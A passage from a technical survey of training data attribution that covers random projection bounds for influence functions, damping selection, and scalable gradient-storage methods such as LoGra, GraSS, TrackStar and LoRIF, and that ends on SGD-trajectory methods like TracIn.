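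The number of models needed may also depend on the purpose. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) uses 20 models to trace the concepts a network has learned, and reports similar results with as few as five.

Making variants of an existing model takes less computation than training several independent ones. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried two ways of doing this in *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*. One uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get several variants without further training. For TRAK, it was enough to compute the factors 1 − pᵢ from these variants and take the gradients from the original model, which avoids most of the extra computation. The other makes several short LoRA fine-tunes of the same model. Compared with independent models, the two approaches reduced training time and storage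 by up to 80% each at a similar LDS. Deng and colleagues tested them on small classifiers and a music-generating transformer, each with 5,000 training examples. Variants of one model also share its random starting point and most of its training history, so averaging them cannot remove the noise from those sources.

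## How large a random projection must be

A longer projection preserves more information about the gradients but takes more computation and storage. Researchers usually justify their choice of length with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which concerns distances between vectors. In 2026, two theoretical studies instead examined how projection affects influence scores. The required length depends on how many curvature directions matter, and therefore on the damping.

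### Distances and inverses

According to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection of n vectors to k numbers each will probably change every squared distance between them by at most a fraction ε, if k is at least a constant times ln(n)/ε². *Spokes* (2026), which describes a method for choosing diverse pretraining documents, uses the explicit condition

k ≥ (4 + 2β) ln(n) / (ε²/2 − ε³/3),

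where the probability of failure is at most n^(−β). For a million gradients with ε = 0.1 and β = 1, k has to be about 17,800. A billion gradients would need only about 26,600, and the number of parameters does not matter at all. The lemma suits the purpose in *Spokes*, which is to compare documents by the similarity of their gradients.

Park and colleagues rely on the same lemma for TRAK. But projection also changes the matrix that the influence formula inverts. Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 100 along the first and 0.01 along the second. Without the minus sign, the undamped influence of an example with gradient (1, 1) on itself is 1/100 + 1/0.01 = 100.01. A projection with random signs might reduce the gradient to a single number by adding its two entries. The gradient then becomes 2, the curvature becomes 100.01, and the score falls to 2²/100.01, or about 0.04. The projection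 has doubled the gradient's squared length but divided the example's score by about 2,500, because nearly all the influence came from the low-curvature direction, which the projection merged with the high-curvature one.

### The threshold without damping

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, worked out how long a projection must be to preserve the influence between any two gradients. Without damping, its length k must be at least the rank of the curvature matrix, which is the number of directions with nonzero curvature. A projection of that length with normally distributed entries preserves all the scores exactly. If k is smaller, the projection sends at least one of these directions to zero. A gradient along that direction has a positive influence on itself but a projected score of zero, so no limit on the relative error can hold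 for all gradients.

In a network with more parameters than training examples, the rank is typically close to the number of examples. For a language model with 7 billion parameters and 500 million training sequences, the projection could therefore shorten the gradients only 14-fold. TRAK uses no damping, and its projection dimension k is far below the rank. Park and colleagues set k to 15,000 for ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images. So TRAK's scores cannot all be close to the undamped influence, and its high LDS needs another explanation.

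### Effective dimension

With damping, the requirement depends not on the rank but on the effective dimension, the sum of the fractions σ/(σ + λ) from the analysis of DataInf:

d_λ = Σᵢ σᵢ / (σᵢ + λ).

For eigenvalues of 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and a damping λ of 1, the terms are 0.99, 0.91, 0.50, 0.09 and 0.01. They add up to an effective dimension of 2.5, while the rank is 5. The difference can be much greater in a large matrix. If 5,000 eigenvalues fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the effective dimension is about 155 for λ = 10⁻⁴ and about 15 for λ = 10⁻².

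Hu and colleagues proved that a projection length on the order of

k ≈ (d_λ + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the damped influence between any two gradients g and g′ is then at most ε √(s(g) s(g′)), where s(g) is the undamped influence of g on itself. This holds for all gradients that are weighted sums of the training gradients. They also proved that the result cannot be improved in general. For normally distributed projections, some curvature matrices produce errors on the order of ε if k is much smaller than d_λ/ε².

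The proof begins by shrinking each direction by the square root of its term in the effective dimension. Steep directions keep almost their full length, directions with curvature far below λ nearly vanish, and the squared lengths after shrinking add up to d_λ. A random projection preserves lengths in this shrunken space once k is on the order of d_λ/ε². The curvature plus λ then changes by a factor within 1 ± ε/2 in every direction, so its inverse also changes little. The projection may get the curvature of a flat direction badly wrong, but this has little effect because the formula divides by σ + λ, which is almost entirely λ in that direction. A more standard argument requires accurate curvature even in flat directions, so it gives a k proportional to the rank.

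A small ε does not ensure accurate scores for gradients that lie mostly in flat directions, because the guarantee bounds the error relative to the undamped influence, which can be much larger than the damped score. In the two-parameter example with λ = 1, the exact damped score is 1/101 + 1/1.01 = 1, and the projected score is 4/101.01 = 0.04, which is 25 times too small. The error is still less than 1% of the undamped influence, which is 100.01.

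### Projecting each Kronecker factor separately

A single random matrix for the whole gradient can be too large to use. *Traceprop* (2026) puts its size at tens of gigabytes for all the layers of a model with 1 billion parameters. Some methods for language models, such as LoGra, therefore use two small matrices per layer, one to shorten the input activations and the other to shorten the output gradients. As *LoRIF* (2026) explains, the length of the projected gradient is the product of the two shortened lengths. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, shortening each side to 64 gives a projected gradient of 4,096 numbers. The two matrices together have 1.3 million entries, while a single matrix that shortened the gradient to the same length would have about 210,000 times as many.

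The saving requires a longer projected gradient. Hu and colleagues analysed curvature of the K-FAC form A ⊗ S. Each of the two projections must reach accuracy ε on its own, which takes a length proportional to 1/ε². The total length is the product of the two, so it grows as 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε² for a single projection. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times the length instead of four times. Hu and colleagues argue that this difference is not the result of a loose proof, but their lower bound covers only single projections. They leave EK-FAC as an open problem because its corrected eigenvalues lack the product structure that the proof uses.

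### Leakage for new queries

The gradient of a new query usually has a component perpendicular to all the training gradients. If the curvature matrix is an average of outer products of those gradients, this component has no effect on the exact influence. After projection it may no longer be perpendicular, and it then adds an error to the score. Hu and colleagues call this leakage. For example, if the only training gradient is (1, 0), with curvature 1 in that direction, and the query gradient is (0, 1), the exact influence is zero. A projection that adds the two entries maps both gradients to 1, and with λ = 1 the projected score is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

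Leakage shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. To bound it for q queries at once, Hu and colleagues need a projection length k on the order of (r + ln(q/δ))/ε², where r is the rank. This length grows only logarithmically with the number of queries, but it grows linearly with the rank, so the guarantee for new queries does not benefit when the effective dimension is smaller than the rank.

Their experiments suggest that this requirement is stricter than necessary. They used logistic regression and a multilayer perceptron on MNIST and a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2, each with 5,000 training examples and 500 held-out queries, and repeated every measurement with five random projections. The eigenvalues fell quickly, so the effective dimension could be far below 5,000. The error, including leakage, began to fall once k was about as large as the effective dimension. The largest of these models is a small image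 classifier, so the experiments do not show how quickly the error would fall in a language model.

### Strong and weak influence in TRAK

Tong and colleagues compared TRAK's scores with the exact effect of deleting one example and finding the new optimum. Their main theorems assume that the model has fewer parameters than training examples, that the optimum is unique, and that the curvature is similar in every direction. Large neural networks usually violate all three assumptions.

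Linearising the network can cause an error as large as the influence itself at both extremes, when the query is identical to the training example and when it is unrelated to any training data. The error from the leave-one-out formula is smaller by a factor of about √N for N training examples. Projection can also cause a large error, and it reduces strong influence more than weak influence.

This difference arises because a gradient's dot product with itself is a sum of positive terms, so keeping k out of p directions leaves a fraction k/p of the sum. For unrelated gradients, the terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so the sum shrinks only by a factor of √(k/p). Keeping a quarter of the directions therefore divides strong scores by four and weak scores by two, which halves the ratio between them. Before projection, this ratio is roughly the length of the true parameter vector, ‖θ*‖.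 For strong scores to remain clearly larger, k must be much greater than p/‖θ*‖². Averaging over an ensemble of M models with independent projections reduces the weak scores further. If TRAK averaged the finished scores, only the product Mk would have to be that large.

The table shows how these errors build up in two experiments. The first is a simulated three-class problem with 200 parameters. Its "separation" is the 5th percentile of examples' influence on themselves divided by the 95th percentile of influence between unrelated pairs, so a value below 1 means the two groups overlap. The second is a logistic regression on CIFAR-10 with 1,800 parameters, in which Tong and colleagues ranked 100 training images for each of 100 test images. The last two columns compare each ranking with the exact one.

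| Scores | Separation | Correct top image | Overlap of the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact influence | 1.66 | 100% | 100% |
| After linearisation | 1.49 | 74% | 77% |
| With the leave-one-out formula | 1.49 | 75% | 77% |
| Projected to 75% of the parameters | 1.42 | 68% | 58% |
| Projected to 50% | 1.11 | 44% | 47% |
| Projected to 25% | 0.89 | 26% | 34% |
| Projected to 10% | 0.42 | not tested | not tested |

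Linearisation made the simulated scores about 1.6 to 1.8 times too large but kept the two groups apart. Linearisation alone was enough to change the exact rankings. On CIFAR-10, the order of the top five images was right for only 6 of the 100 test images, and the order of the top ten was never right. TRAK is therefore better suited to finding a group of influential examples than to ranking them, and it needs a large enough projection to find the group.

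Under both theories, an undamped projection shorter than the rank cannot preserve influence scores in general. When there are fewer parameters than examples, the rank is at most the number of parameters, and Tong and colleagues find that scores shrink once k falls below that number. They add that strong and weak influence can still be told apart after the exact values are lost. Hu and colleagues compare projected scores only with the unprojected formula, so they do not address this weaker goal or the error from linearisation.

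Neither theory fully explains TRAK's results on large networks. For the language model mT5-small, Park and colleagues projected 300 million parameters to 4,000 numbers, a fraction of 1 in 75,000, which is far below those in the table. Tong and colleagues outline a damped version of their analysis for models like this one, which have many more parameters than training examples. The scores shrink in the same way, but the proof is incomplete. The rapidly falling eigenvalues that Hu and colleagues measured may partly explain TRAK's results, because a short projection has fewer important directions to preserve when most of the curvature lies in a few directions.

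### Choosing damping and length together

On CIFAR-2, Park and colleagues found that TRAK's LDS rose with the projection dimension k at first but then fell, even though a longer projection preserves dot products better. They also found that the best k was larger for larger ensembles. They suggested that a short projection has a regularising effect, which competes with the loss of accuracy in the dot products.

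Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, attribute the fall to a lack of damping. They varied the damping and k together and computed the LDS from 50 retrained models. At k = 8,192, TRAK did badly with little damping, but once they had tuned the damping, the longer projection gave a higher LDS than shorter ones. They argue that a longer projection brings the projected curvature matrix closer to having no inverse. For 10,000 random-noise gradients, for example, the smallest eigenvalue is about 47% of the average at k = 1,000 but only 1% at k = 8,192. Inverting the matrix magnifies errors along directions with small eigenvalues, and TRAK itself has no damping to limit this. A short projection seems to have substituted for damping, which would explain how TRAK succeeds with k so far below the threshold for preserving undamped influence.

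However, one cannot choose the damping by minimising the projection error. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, that error was lowest with heavy damping, while the LDS was usually highest at an intermediate value. The error falls partly because it is measured relative to the undamped influence, which stays the same while heavy damping shrinks all the scores. Heavily damped scores are also close to gradient dot products, which random projections preserve easily.

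Hu and colleagues therefore recommend two stages:

1. Take a large k and a small validation set, try a range of damping values, and keep the value λ* that gives the highest LDS, or the best result on whatever task the scores are for.
2. Compute the effective dimension at λ* and set k to at least C times that number.

In the experiments, a C between 10 and 100 was enough. For an effective dimension of 155, this gives projection sizes anywhere from 1,550 to 15,500, and the upper figure is three times the number of training examples used. The second stage also requires the eigenvalues of the curvature matrix. With 5,000 examples, a computer can find them from a 5,000 × 5,000 table of dot products, but with hundreds of millions of examples they would have to be estimated.

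If the goal is a high LDS, the first stage requires retraining many models, which is rarely affordable for a large one. Wang and colleagues offer a way to choose the damping without retraining. For a query gradient v and curvature matrix F, they compute

tⱼ = vᵀ (F + λI)⁻ʲ F v for j = 1, 2 and 3,

and combine the three numbers into the indicator ξ = t₂ / √(t₁t₃), which lies between 0 and 1. The indicator approaches 1 when λ is so large that all damped curvatures are nearly equal. They choose the λ for which the average of ξ over a set of queries is closest to 0.5. Take the five eigenvalues from the earlier example, and a query gradient whose squared component in each direction equals the curvature there. Then ξ is 0.05 without damping, 0.42 for λ = 1 and 0.53 for λ = 2, so the rule picks a value between 1 and 2.

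The theory behind the indicator gives only a sufficient condition for more damping to improve a metric closely related to the LDS, and the threshold of 0.5 is empirical. Wang and colleagues tested the indicator in six settings, from logistic regression to a music-generating transformer. The chosen damping generally gave a much higher LDS than no damping, and in many cases came close to the best value. The indicator was derived from the influence function but also worked for TRAK. The simpler rule of setting λ to a fixed percentile of the eigenvalues did not work consistently.

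## Computing and storing gradients for millions of training examples

A Kronecker factorisation or a random projection makes the inverse practical to compute, but scoring a corpus still requires a gradient for every example. Computing these gradients takes a pass over the corpus that needs about as much computation as training. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, note that this pass often costs more than $1 million for a large language model. New queries require another pass unless the gradients are saved or many queries share one pass.

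Gradients for millions of training examples can be stored only after compression. At 16 bits per number, the gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB. Projecting it to 4,096 numbers reduces it to 8 KB, so the gradients for 500 million training sequences need 4 terabytes instead of 7 exabytes. In practice, researchers keep many more than 4,096 numbers per example to preserve accuracy. An ordinary projection can also take longer to compute than the gradient.

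### Filtering candidates and sharing a pass between queries

Grosse and colleagues did not store training gradients for their models of up to 52 billion parameters. One of their two solutions was to filter the corpus by word overlap with the query, using a standard search technique called TF-IDF. It gives a token less weight the more documents contain it, and scores each document by adding up the weights of the tokens it shares with the query. In a collection of a million documents, a token that occurs in 100 of them has a weight of 9.2, and one that occurs in half of them has a weight of 0.7. They kept the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences and computed gradients only for those.

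The filter saves a lot of computation but biases the results. It removes sequences that share few words with the query, such as the English texts that influenced answers in Korean and Turkish. It also makes queries hard to compare, because differences between their influential sequences may come from the filter rather than the model.

The other solution, query batching, computes each training gradient once and compares it with many queries before discarding it. This works because the training gradient does not depend on the query, but all the query vectors have to fit in memory. Each query vector is the query's gradient multiplied by the inverse curvature. To save memory, Grosse and colleagues approximated each layer's part of this vector with a rank-32 matrix. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, this takes 32 × (4,096 + 16,384) = 655,360 numbers, about a hundredth of the full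 67 million. The approximation hardly changed the scores, and it let hundreds of queries fit in memory at once. Query batching avoids the bias of the filter, but a query that arrives later needs a new pass over the training examples.

### LoGra: projecting before multiplying

To answer later queries without a new pass, Choe and colleagues store compressed gradients on disk. A single random matrix that projects 8 billion parameters to about 4,000 numbers would fill 128 terabytes. Their method, LoGra (low-rank gradient projection), avoids it with the two small random matrices per layer described in the previous section. Because a layer's gradient ∇W is a sum of outer products gₜaₜᵀ over tokens, multiplying it by one matrix on each side gives

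P_out ∇W P_inᵀ = Σₜ (P_out gₜ)(P_in aₜ)ᵀ.

The right-hand side projects the output gradients and activations before multiplying them, so the full gradient never has to be stored in memory. The projection matrices for the 8-billion-parameter model take up about 1 GB.

The implementation gives each layer a side branch made of P_in, a small matrix B filled with zeros, and P_outᵀ. Because B is zero, the branch does not change the layer's output, but the gradient with respect to B equals the projected gradient, so ordinary training software can compute it. LoGra then builds a curvature matrix for each layer from the projected gradients, without assuming that the matrix has a Kronecker structure.

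Choe and colleagues compared LoGra with EK-FAC on Llama3-8B-Instruct and a billion tokens of web text, using one A100 processor.

| | EK-FAC | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, tokens per second | 1,740 for the factors, 419 for the eigenvalues | 4,696 |
| Storage | 89 GB | 3.5 TB |
| Queries per batch | 4 | 256 |
| Scoring, query–example pairs per second | 12.2 | 79,004 |
| GPU memory during scoring | 75 GB | 15 GB |

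At these speeds, LoGra takes about 59 hours to build its store and less than two hours to score 256 queries. Choe and colleagues estimate that EK-FAC would take 11,300 hours for the same queries. At their price of $4 an hour, EK-FAC would cost about $45,000 and LoGra less than $250.

However, the ratio of about 6,500 between the two scoring speeds overstates LoGra's advantage. EK-FAC recomputed every training gradient for each batch of four queries, or 64 times for 256 queries. With the rank-32 compression of Grosse and colleagues, a single pass of roughly 180 hours might have been enough. LoGra's benefit is clearest for the next set of queries, which takes another two hours instead of 180.

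The compression slightly reduces accuracy. On a perceptron, a ResNet-9 and GPT-2, all small enough for repeated retraining, LoGra did a little worse than EK-FAC but clearly better than the gradient dot product. Choe and colleagues also tried projecting onto the leading K-FAC eigenvectors instead of random directions. This improved accuracy on the two image tasks but not on GPT-2, so they used random projections for the larger models. On those models they checked only whether the top-ranked training examples resembled the query. The examples generally did for Llama3-8B-Instruct and the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT2-XL, but less often for Pythia-1.4B.

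### GraSS: skipping most of the entries

LoGra still multiplies two long vectors by dense random matrices for every token. *GraSS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) reduces this computation by taking advantage of the many gradient entries that are zero or unimportant.

Zeros are common in the gradient of a single example, partly because activation functions such as ReLU set negative values to zero. A sparse projection assigns each nonzero entry a random position in the output and a random sign, then adds up the entries that share a position. For example, the gradient (0, 3, 0, 0, −1, 0, 2, 0) can be projected to three numbers. If the 3 goes to the first position with a plus sign, the −1 to the third with a minus sign, and the 2 to the first with a minus sign, the output is (1, 0, 1). This takes one addition per nonzero entry, however long the output is, whereas a dense projection takes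 one multiplication per nonzero entry for every number in the output.

GraSS saves more by first discarding most of the gradient. The simplest version keeps a random subset of the entries. Another version learns which entries to keep by maximising the correlation between the dot products before and after masking, with a penalty on the number of entries kept. The sparse projection then shortens what is left. The amount of work depends on the number of entries kept, not on the size of the model.

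For linear layers, a variant called FactGraSS masks the activations and output gradients before multiplying them. In a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, LoGra needs about 524,000 multiplications per token to shorten both vectors to 64 numbers each. FactGraSS needs none to pick 128 entries from each vector, and 16,384 to multiply the two shortened vectors. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, FactGraSS compressed gradients at up to 2.65 times the speed of LoGra. The speedup is smaller than the reduction in multiplications because GPUs are very efficient at dense multiplication but handle scattered memory access badly. Hu and colleagues had to write their own GPU routine for the sparse projection.

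A random mask also lacks the theoretical guarantees of a random projection, because it loses all the influence that acts through the discarded parameters. The evidence for using one comes from experiments, in which attribution remained competitive with that of slower methods.

### TrackStar and the problem of large gradients

Influence scores favour examples with large gradients, and compression does not correct this. Suppose the query gradient is (1, 0) and two training examples have gradients (1, 0) and (3, 10). The dot products are 1 and 3, so the second example ranks higher even though its gradient points mostly in another direction. Dividing each gradient by its length changes the scores to 1 and 0.29. In text, long passages tend to have large gradients, and without normalisation they appear among the top results for unrelated queries. Choe and colleagues also saw such outliers, and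 corrected for them by normalising each score by the training example's influence on itself.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, combined normalisation with several other corrections in a method called TrackStar. It turns the gradient of each query and each training example into a vector in four steps:

1. Divide each entry by its typical size, the square root of its average squared value. The optimiser Adafactor already estimates these averages during training.
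2. Project the result to 65,536 numbers, using a two-sided projection equivalent to LoGra's.
3. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R = w R_query + (1 − w) R_train is a weighted average of two curvature matrices, one from the query gradients and one from the training gradients.
4. Divide the vector by its length.

The score is the dot product of the two vectors. Including the query gradients in R reduces the effect of what the queries share. Factual queries often share a template, such as "… is located in the following country:", and without this correction the top results included many passages that only resembled the template. Chang and colleagues chose w so that R would weaken about 1,000 of the 65,536 directions, which gave w values of 0.90 and 0.99.

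The researchers then applied TrackStar to the whole pretraining corpus of a model with 8 billion parameters. The corpus was English C4, a collection of web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. The stored vectors took up 87 terabytes, or about 240 KB per passage. The researchers compared each of 5,415 factual queries with every passage, without filtering any out first, and retrieved the top ten passages for each query.

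One test of these passages used a language model to judge whether each passage states the fact. The other, the tail-patch test, trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Gecko, in the table, is a text-embedding model that compares texts by meaning.

| Method | Queries with the fact stated in the top ten | Average change in probability (percentage points) |
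|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83 |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54 |
| Gradient dot product, with step 1 | 1.5% | +0.04 |
| The same, divided by length | 39.3% | +1.95 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11 |

Normalising the length accounts for most of the improvement over the dot product. The size of the search also matters. When Chang and colleagues ran TRAK with 300 distractors per query, as Park and colleagues had, it worked about as well as in the original study, but it almost never found the right sentence when they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences.

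BM25 was much better at finding text that states the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer 2.5 times as much. In the Wikipedia search, even sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's choices. Many influential passages seem to support an answer indirectly. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, Addis Ababa, the top passage was a biography of another man named Alemayehu, which might strengthen the link between the name and Ethiopia. For a person's native language, Dutch, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Other passages were plainly noise, such as a podcast page about comics that ranked first for the city where Cadillac was founded. In larger models and after longer training, the influential passages stated the fact more often.

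The tail-patch test favours gradient methods, though. A small training step changes the log-probability of an answer roughly in proportion to a dot product of gradients, which is close to what these methods calculate. If the model learned a fact from a passage early in training, further training on that passage may also have little effect at the end. The test therefore measures the effect of further training on a passage, not what the model would have failed to learn without it. Park and colleagues found the same mismatch for TRAK in a retraining test, which is stronger evidence, but they tested only fine-tuning.

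### LoRIF: low-rank storage and a 70-billion-parameter model

Large stores are slow to search because most of the time goes into reading them. In one test on GPT-2 with 233,000 training sequences, LoGra took 211 seconds to answer about 1,000 queries and spent 96% of that time loading gradients. *LoRIF* shrinks the store by approximating each layer's projected gradient as an outer product of two vectors, uvᵀ, or as a sum of a few such products. With a single product per layer, the dot product of two gradients is (u·u′)(v·v′), which can be computed without reconstructing the matrices. This version cut the total time in the GPT-2 test to 11 seconds. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used LoRIF to store each 32 × 32 projected gradient as 64 numbers instead of 1,024.

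This approximation loses a lot of information. A single outer product captured only 30% to 39% of the squared size of the projected gradients in GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3-7B. LoRIF compensates by using a much larger projection. Doubling both sides of the projected matrix quadruples its entries but only doubles the storage. On GPT-2, this doubling improved the linear datamodeling score (LDS) more than keeping four times as many outer products did.

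A larger projection also means a larger curvature matrix. For the largest layers of OLMo-3-7B, one setting projects the gradient to a 256 × 688 matrix with 176,128 entries. The curvature matrix would then take up 124 GB for each such layer. LoRIF computes only the r leading eigenvectors eⱼ and their eigenvalues σⱼ, and treats the curvature in all other directions as zero. Apart from its sign, the score of two gradients g and g′ is

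(1/λ) [g·g′ − Σⱼ σⱼ/(σⱼ + λ) (eⱼ·g)(eⱼ·g′)],

where the sum runs over the r eigenvectors. The Arnoldi method discards low-curvature directions, but this formula keeps them and divides by λ, which is nearly correct when their curvature is far below λ.

The largest tests used the fine-tuning data of two open models, with 2.2 million examples for OLMo-3-7B and 3.8 million for Apertus-70B. The table shows LoRIF with a smaller and a larger projection for each model. Preparation used one H200 processor for OLMo and two for Apertus.

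| Model | Method | Tail-patch gain | Storage | Time for 1,000 queries | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | LoGra | 0.546% | 1,639 GiB | 782 s | 68 hours |
| | LoRIF, smaller | 0.495% | 81 GiB | 36 s | 68 hours |
| | LoRIF, larger | 0.986% | 647 GiB | 470 s | 72 hours |
| Apertus-70B | LoGra | 0.177% | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s | 180 hours |
| | LoRIF, smaller | 0.262% | 334 GiB | 223 s | 186 hours |
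| | LoRIF, larger | 0.391% | 1,335 GiB | 844 s | 200 hours |

For both models, the larger setting found more influential examples than LoGra and used less storage. The gains for OLMo and Apertus are not comparable because the extra training step used different learning rates and different numbers of examples (8 for OLMo and 48 for Apertus). No retraining test exists at this scale, but on GPT-2, tail-patch gains rose and fell with the LDS across gradient methods, which supports using these gains as a substitute for retraining tests.

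The compression reduced accuracy on GPT-2. With a single outer product and 17 GiB of storage, LoRIF had an LDS of 0.207, close to LoGra's 0.214 with 144 GiB. Storing the same projected gradients in full would have raised the LDS to 0.353 but taken 2,298 GiB. EK-FAC, which does not compress the gradients, scored 0.394 but needed 20 hours for 487 queries.

LoRIF does not shorten the pass over the training data, which takes nearly all of the preparation time. Reddy and colleagues shortened it by running the backward pass through only the last four transformer blocks. They also dropped the curvature term, since they only needed a ranking. Their method processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses. Models trained on the remaining data were up to 22% less vulnerable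 to an automated jailbreak attack. However, Grosse and colleagues found that the middle layers matter most for abstract matches, so a method restricted to the last few blocks could miss some kinds of influence.

### Encoders that predict influence

An alternative is to train a small text encoder to predict influence, so that most training examples never need a gradient. The encoder turns each text into a short vector, and the similarity between two vectors is the predicted influence.

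*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) trains an encoder to reproduce gradient rankings. The training targets are cosine similarities between the gradients of sampled examples and queries, with gradients computed only for the parameters of a LoRA adapter. With Qwen3-4B as the model under study, a 68-million-parameter encoder scored examples 35 times as fast as LoGra, and 18 times as fast as LoGra applied to a smaller model of 1.7 billion parameters. Including setup time, the encoder became faster overall than LoGra on the smaller model after about 25,000 examples.

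In one test, Influcoder had to find 66 toxic conversations in a pool of 10,000. Its average precision was 0.646, compared with 0.659 for LESS, which computes LoRA gradients for every example. Influcoder took about six minutes, including setup, while LESS took 80. But Influcoder's accuracy drops sharply on kinds of text absent from its training data. Its training targets also omit the inverse curvature, so even a perfect imitation of them would reproduce the errors of gradient similarity.

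*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AirRep, which learns from the results of actual training instead. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a 500-million-parameter model on 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples each and recorded its losses on held-out examples. They then trained a 30-million-parameter encoder to predict which of two subsets would give the lower loss. To score a subset, AirRep takes a weighted average of its examples' vectors, giving more weight to examples with strong positive or negative similarity to the query. It therefore does not assume that the effects of examples add up.

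Sun and colleagues tested AirRep on four instruction datasets that they had kept out of its encoder's training. AirRep had an average LDS of 0.262, compared with 0.185 for LoGra, which used 48 times as much storage. AirRep also processed examples about 80 times as fast. Most of the difference in LDS came from Alpaca and the safety dataset SafeRLHF, while the two methods were nearly equal on FLAN and Tulu. On SafeRLHF, the encoder matched LoGra even before Sun and colleagues had trained it. The 10,000 fine-tuning runs are practical for a small model but not for a large one, so AirRep depends on how well influence in small models carries over to larger ones.

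### Software libraries

Most of these methods once required custom code, but software libraries now provide them. One such library, Bergson (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), supports both storing and recomputing gradients. In one mode, it saves them to disk, optionally compressed, and finds the best matches for each new query with either an exact search or a faster approximate one. In the other, it computes each training gradient, scores it against a fixed set of queries and discards it. This needs very little storage and no compression, but every new set of queries requires another pass over the training data. The library can divide the work among processors on several machines.

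The library *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects gradients from existing training programs without changes to their training loops. It also estimates how many operations each way of representing the gradients would require in each layer, and uses the one that requires fewer. This choice does not change the scores. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs and sequences of 512 tokens, comparing two gradients directly from their activations and output gradients takes about 5 billion multiplications, while building both full gradients first takes 69 billion. But with 256 queries and 256 training examples, building each gradient once and reusing it takes about a sixteenth of the work of comparing every pair directly.

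On four H200 processors, dattri-LLM was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library in each setting. It ran gradient dot products, K-FAC and EK-FAC on models of up to 110 billion parameters. For dot products, it was 2.7 to 3.5 times as fast as Kronfluence and 1.4 to 8.9 times as fast as Bergson. Its lead over both was larger for K-FAC and EK-FAC, but that comparison is less even because dattri-LLM used compressed curvature factors and they used full-size ones. LogIX, which Choe and colleagues wrote for LoGra, also compresses the factors, and dattri-LLM was on average 3.8 times as fast as LogIX on models of up to 32 billion parameters. Each run scored only 512 training sequences, so the test did not measure the time needed to read and search stored gradients for millions of sequences.

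## Summing influence along the training run: TracIn, SOURCE and optimiser-aware estimates

The influence formula uses only a model's final parameters, so it does not account for when the model was trained on an example. Trajectory methods instead compute influence from the steps of the training run. They do not require training to have reached an optimum, and they can account for the learning rate, the optimiser and the order of the data. Following every step takes an enormous amount of storage, so most of these methods use a few saved checkpoints or ignore part of what happens after the model is trained on the example.

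### Leaving out one example at one step

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, worked out how the final parameters would differ if training had started from the same point and used the same batches, but had left out one example. They considered stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the parameters against the average gradient of a small batch. With learning rate η_t and batch size B, step t is

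θ_{t+1} = θ_t − (η_t/B) Σᵢ ∇L(zᵢ, θ_t),

where the sum runs over the batch. Suppose the run uses example z only at step s. Leaving it out displaces the parameters after that step by

δ_{s+1} = (η_s/B) ∇L(z, θ_s).

The later steps use the same batches as before but start from the displaced parameters. There, the batch gradient differs by about H_t δ_t, where H_t is the Hessian of the loss on batch t. The step subtracts η_t times this difference, so

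δ_{t+1} ≈ (I − η_t H_t) δ_t.

Repeating this until the last step, T − 1, and multiplying by the query gradient gives

change in f ≈ (η_s/B) ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) ∇L(z, θ_s).

There is no minus sign because this is the effect of removing the example. If the run uses z several times, Hara and colleagues add up the effects.

The factors in brackets describe how later training changes the displacement. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each step keeps 90% of it, so 0.5% remains after 50 steps, compared with 99.5% when the curvature is 0.001. The displacement grows along a direction of negative curvature, but the formula still works because it contains no inverse.

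The calculation runs backward through training:

1. During training, save the parameters, the learning rate and the list of examples in the batch at every step.
2. Afterwards, set a vector u equal to the query gradient.
3. Go from the last step to the first. At each step, add (η_t/B) uᵀ∇L(z, θ_t) to the score of every example z in the batch, then replace u with u − η_t H_t u.

One backward pass scores every training example for one query and, like LiSSA, never forms the Hessian. But it requires the parameters from every training step, which would fill 1.4 petabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters and 100,000 steps. In 2024, Bae, Lin and colleagues wrote in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that exact unrolling had been used on models of at most 300,000 parameters, as far as they knew. (Exact metagradients, the subject of the next section, save only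 some steps and recompute the others.) Unrolling only the last pass over the data takes less storage but misses the effect of earlier training.

### TracIn: adding up gradient dot products

The simplest shortcut is to ignore later training by replacing every factor I − ηH with I, which leaves a sum of gradient dot products. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) arrived at a similar sum by asking how much the loss on a test example z′ fell at the steps that used z. If each step uses a single example, these falls, summed over all training examples, exactly equal the total fall in the loss on z′ between the start and end of training.

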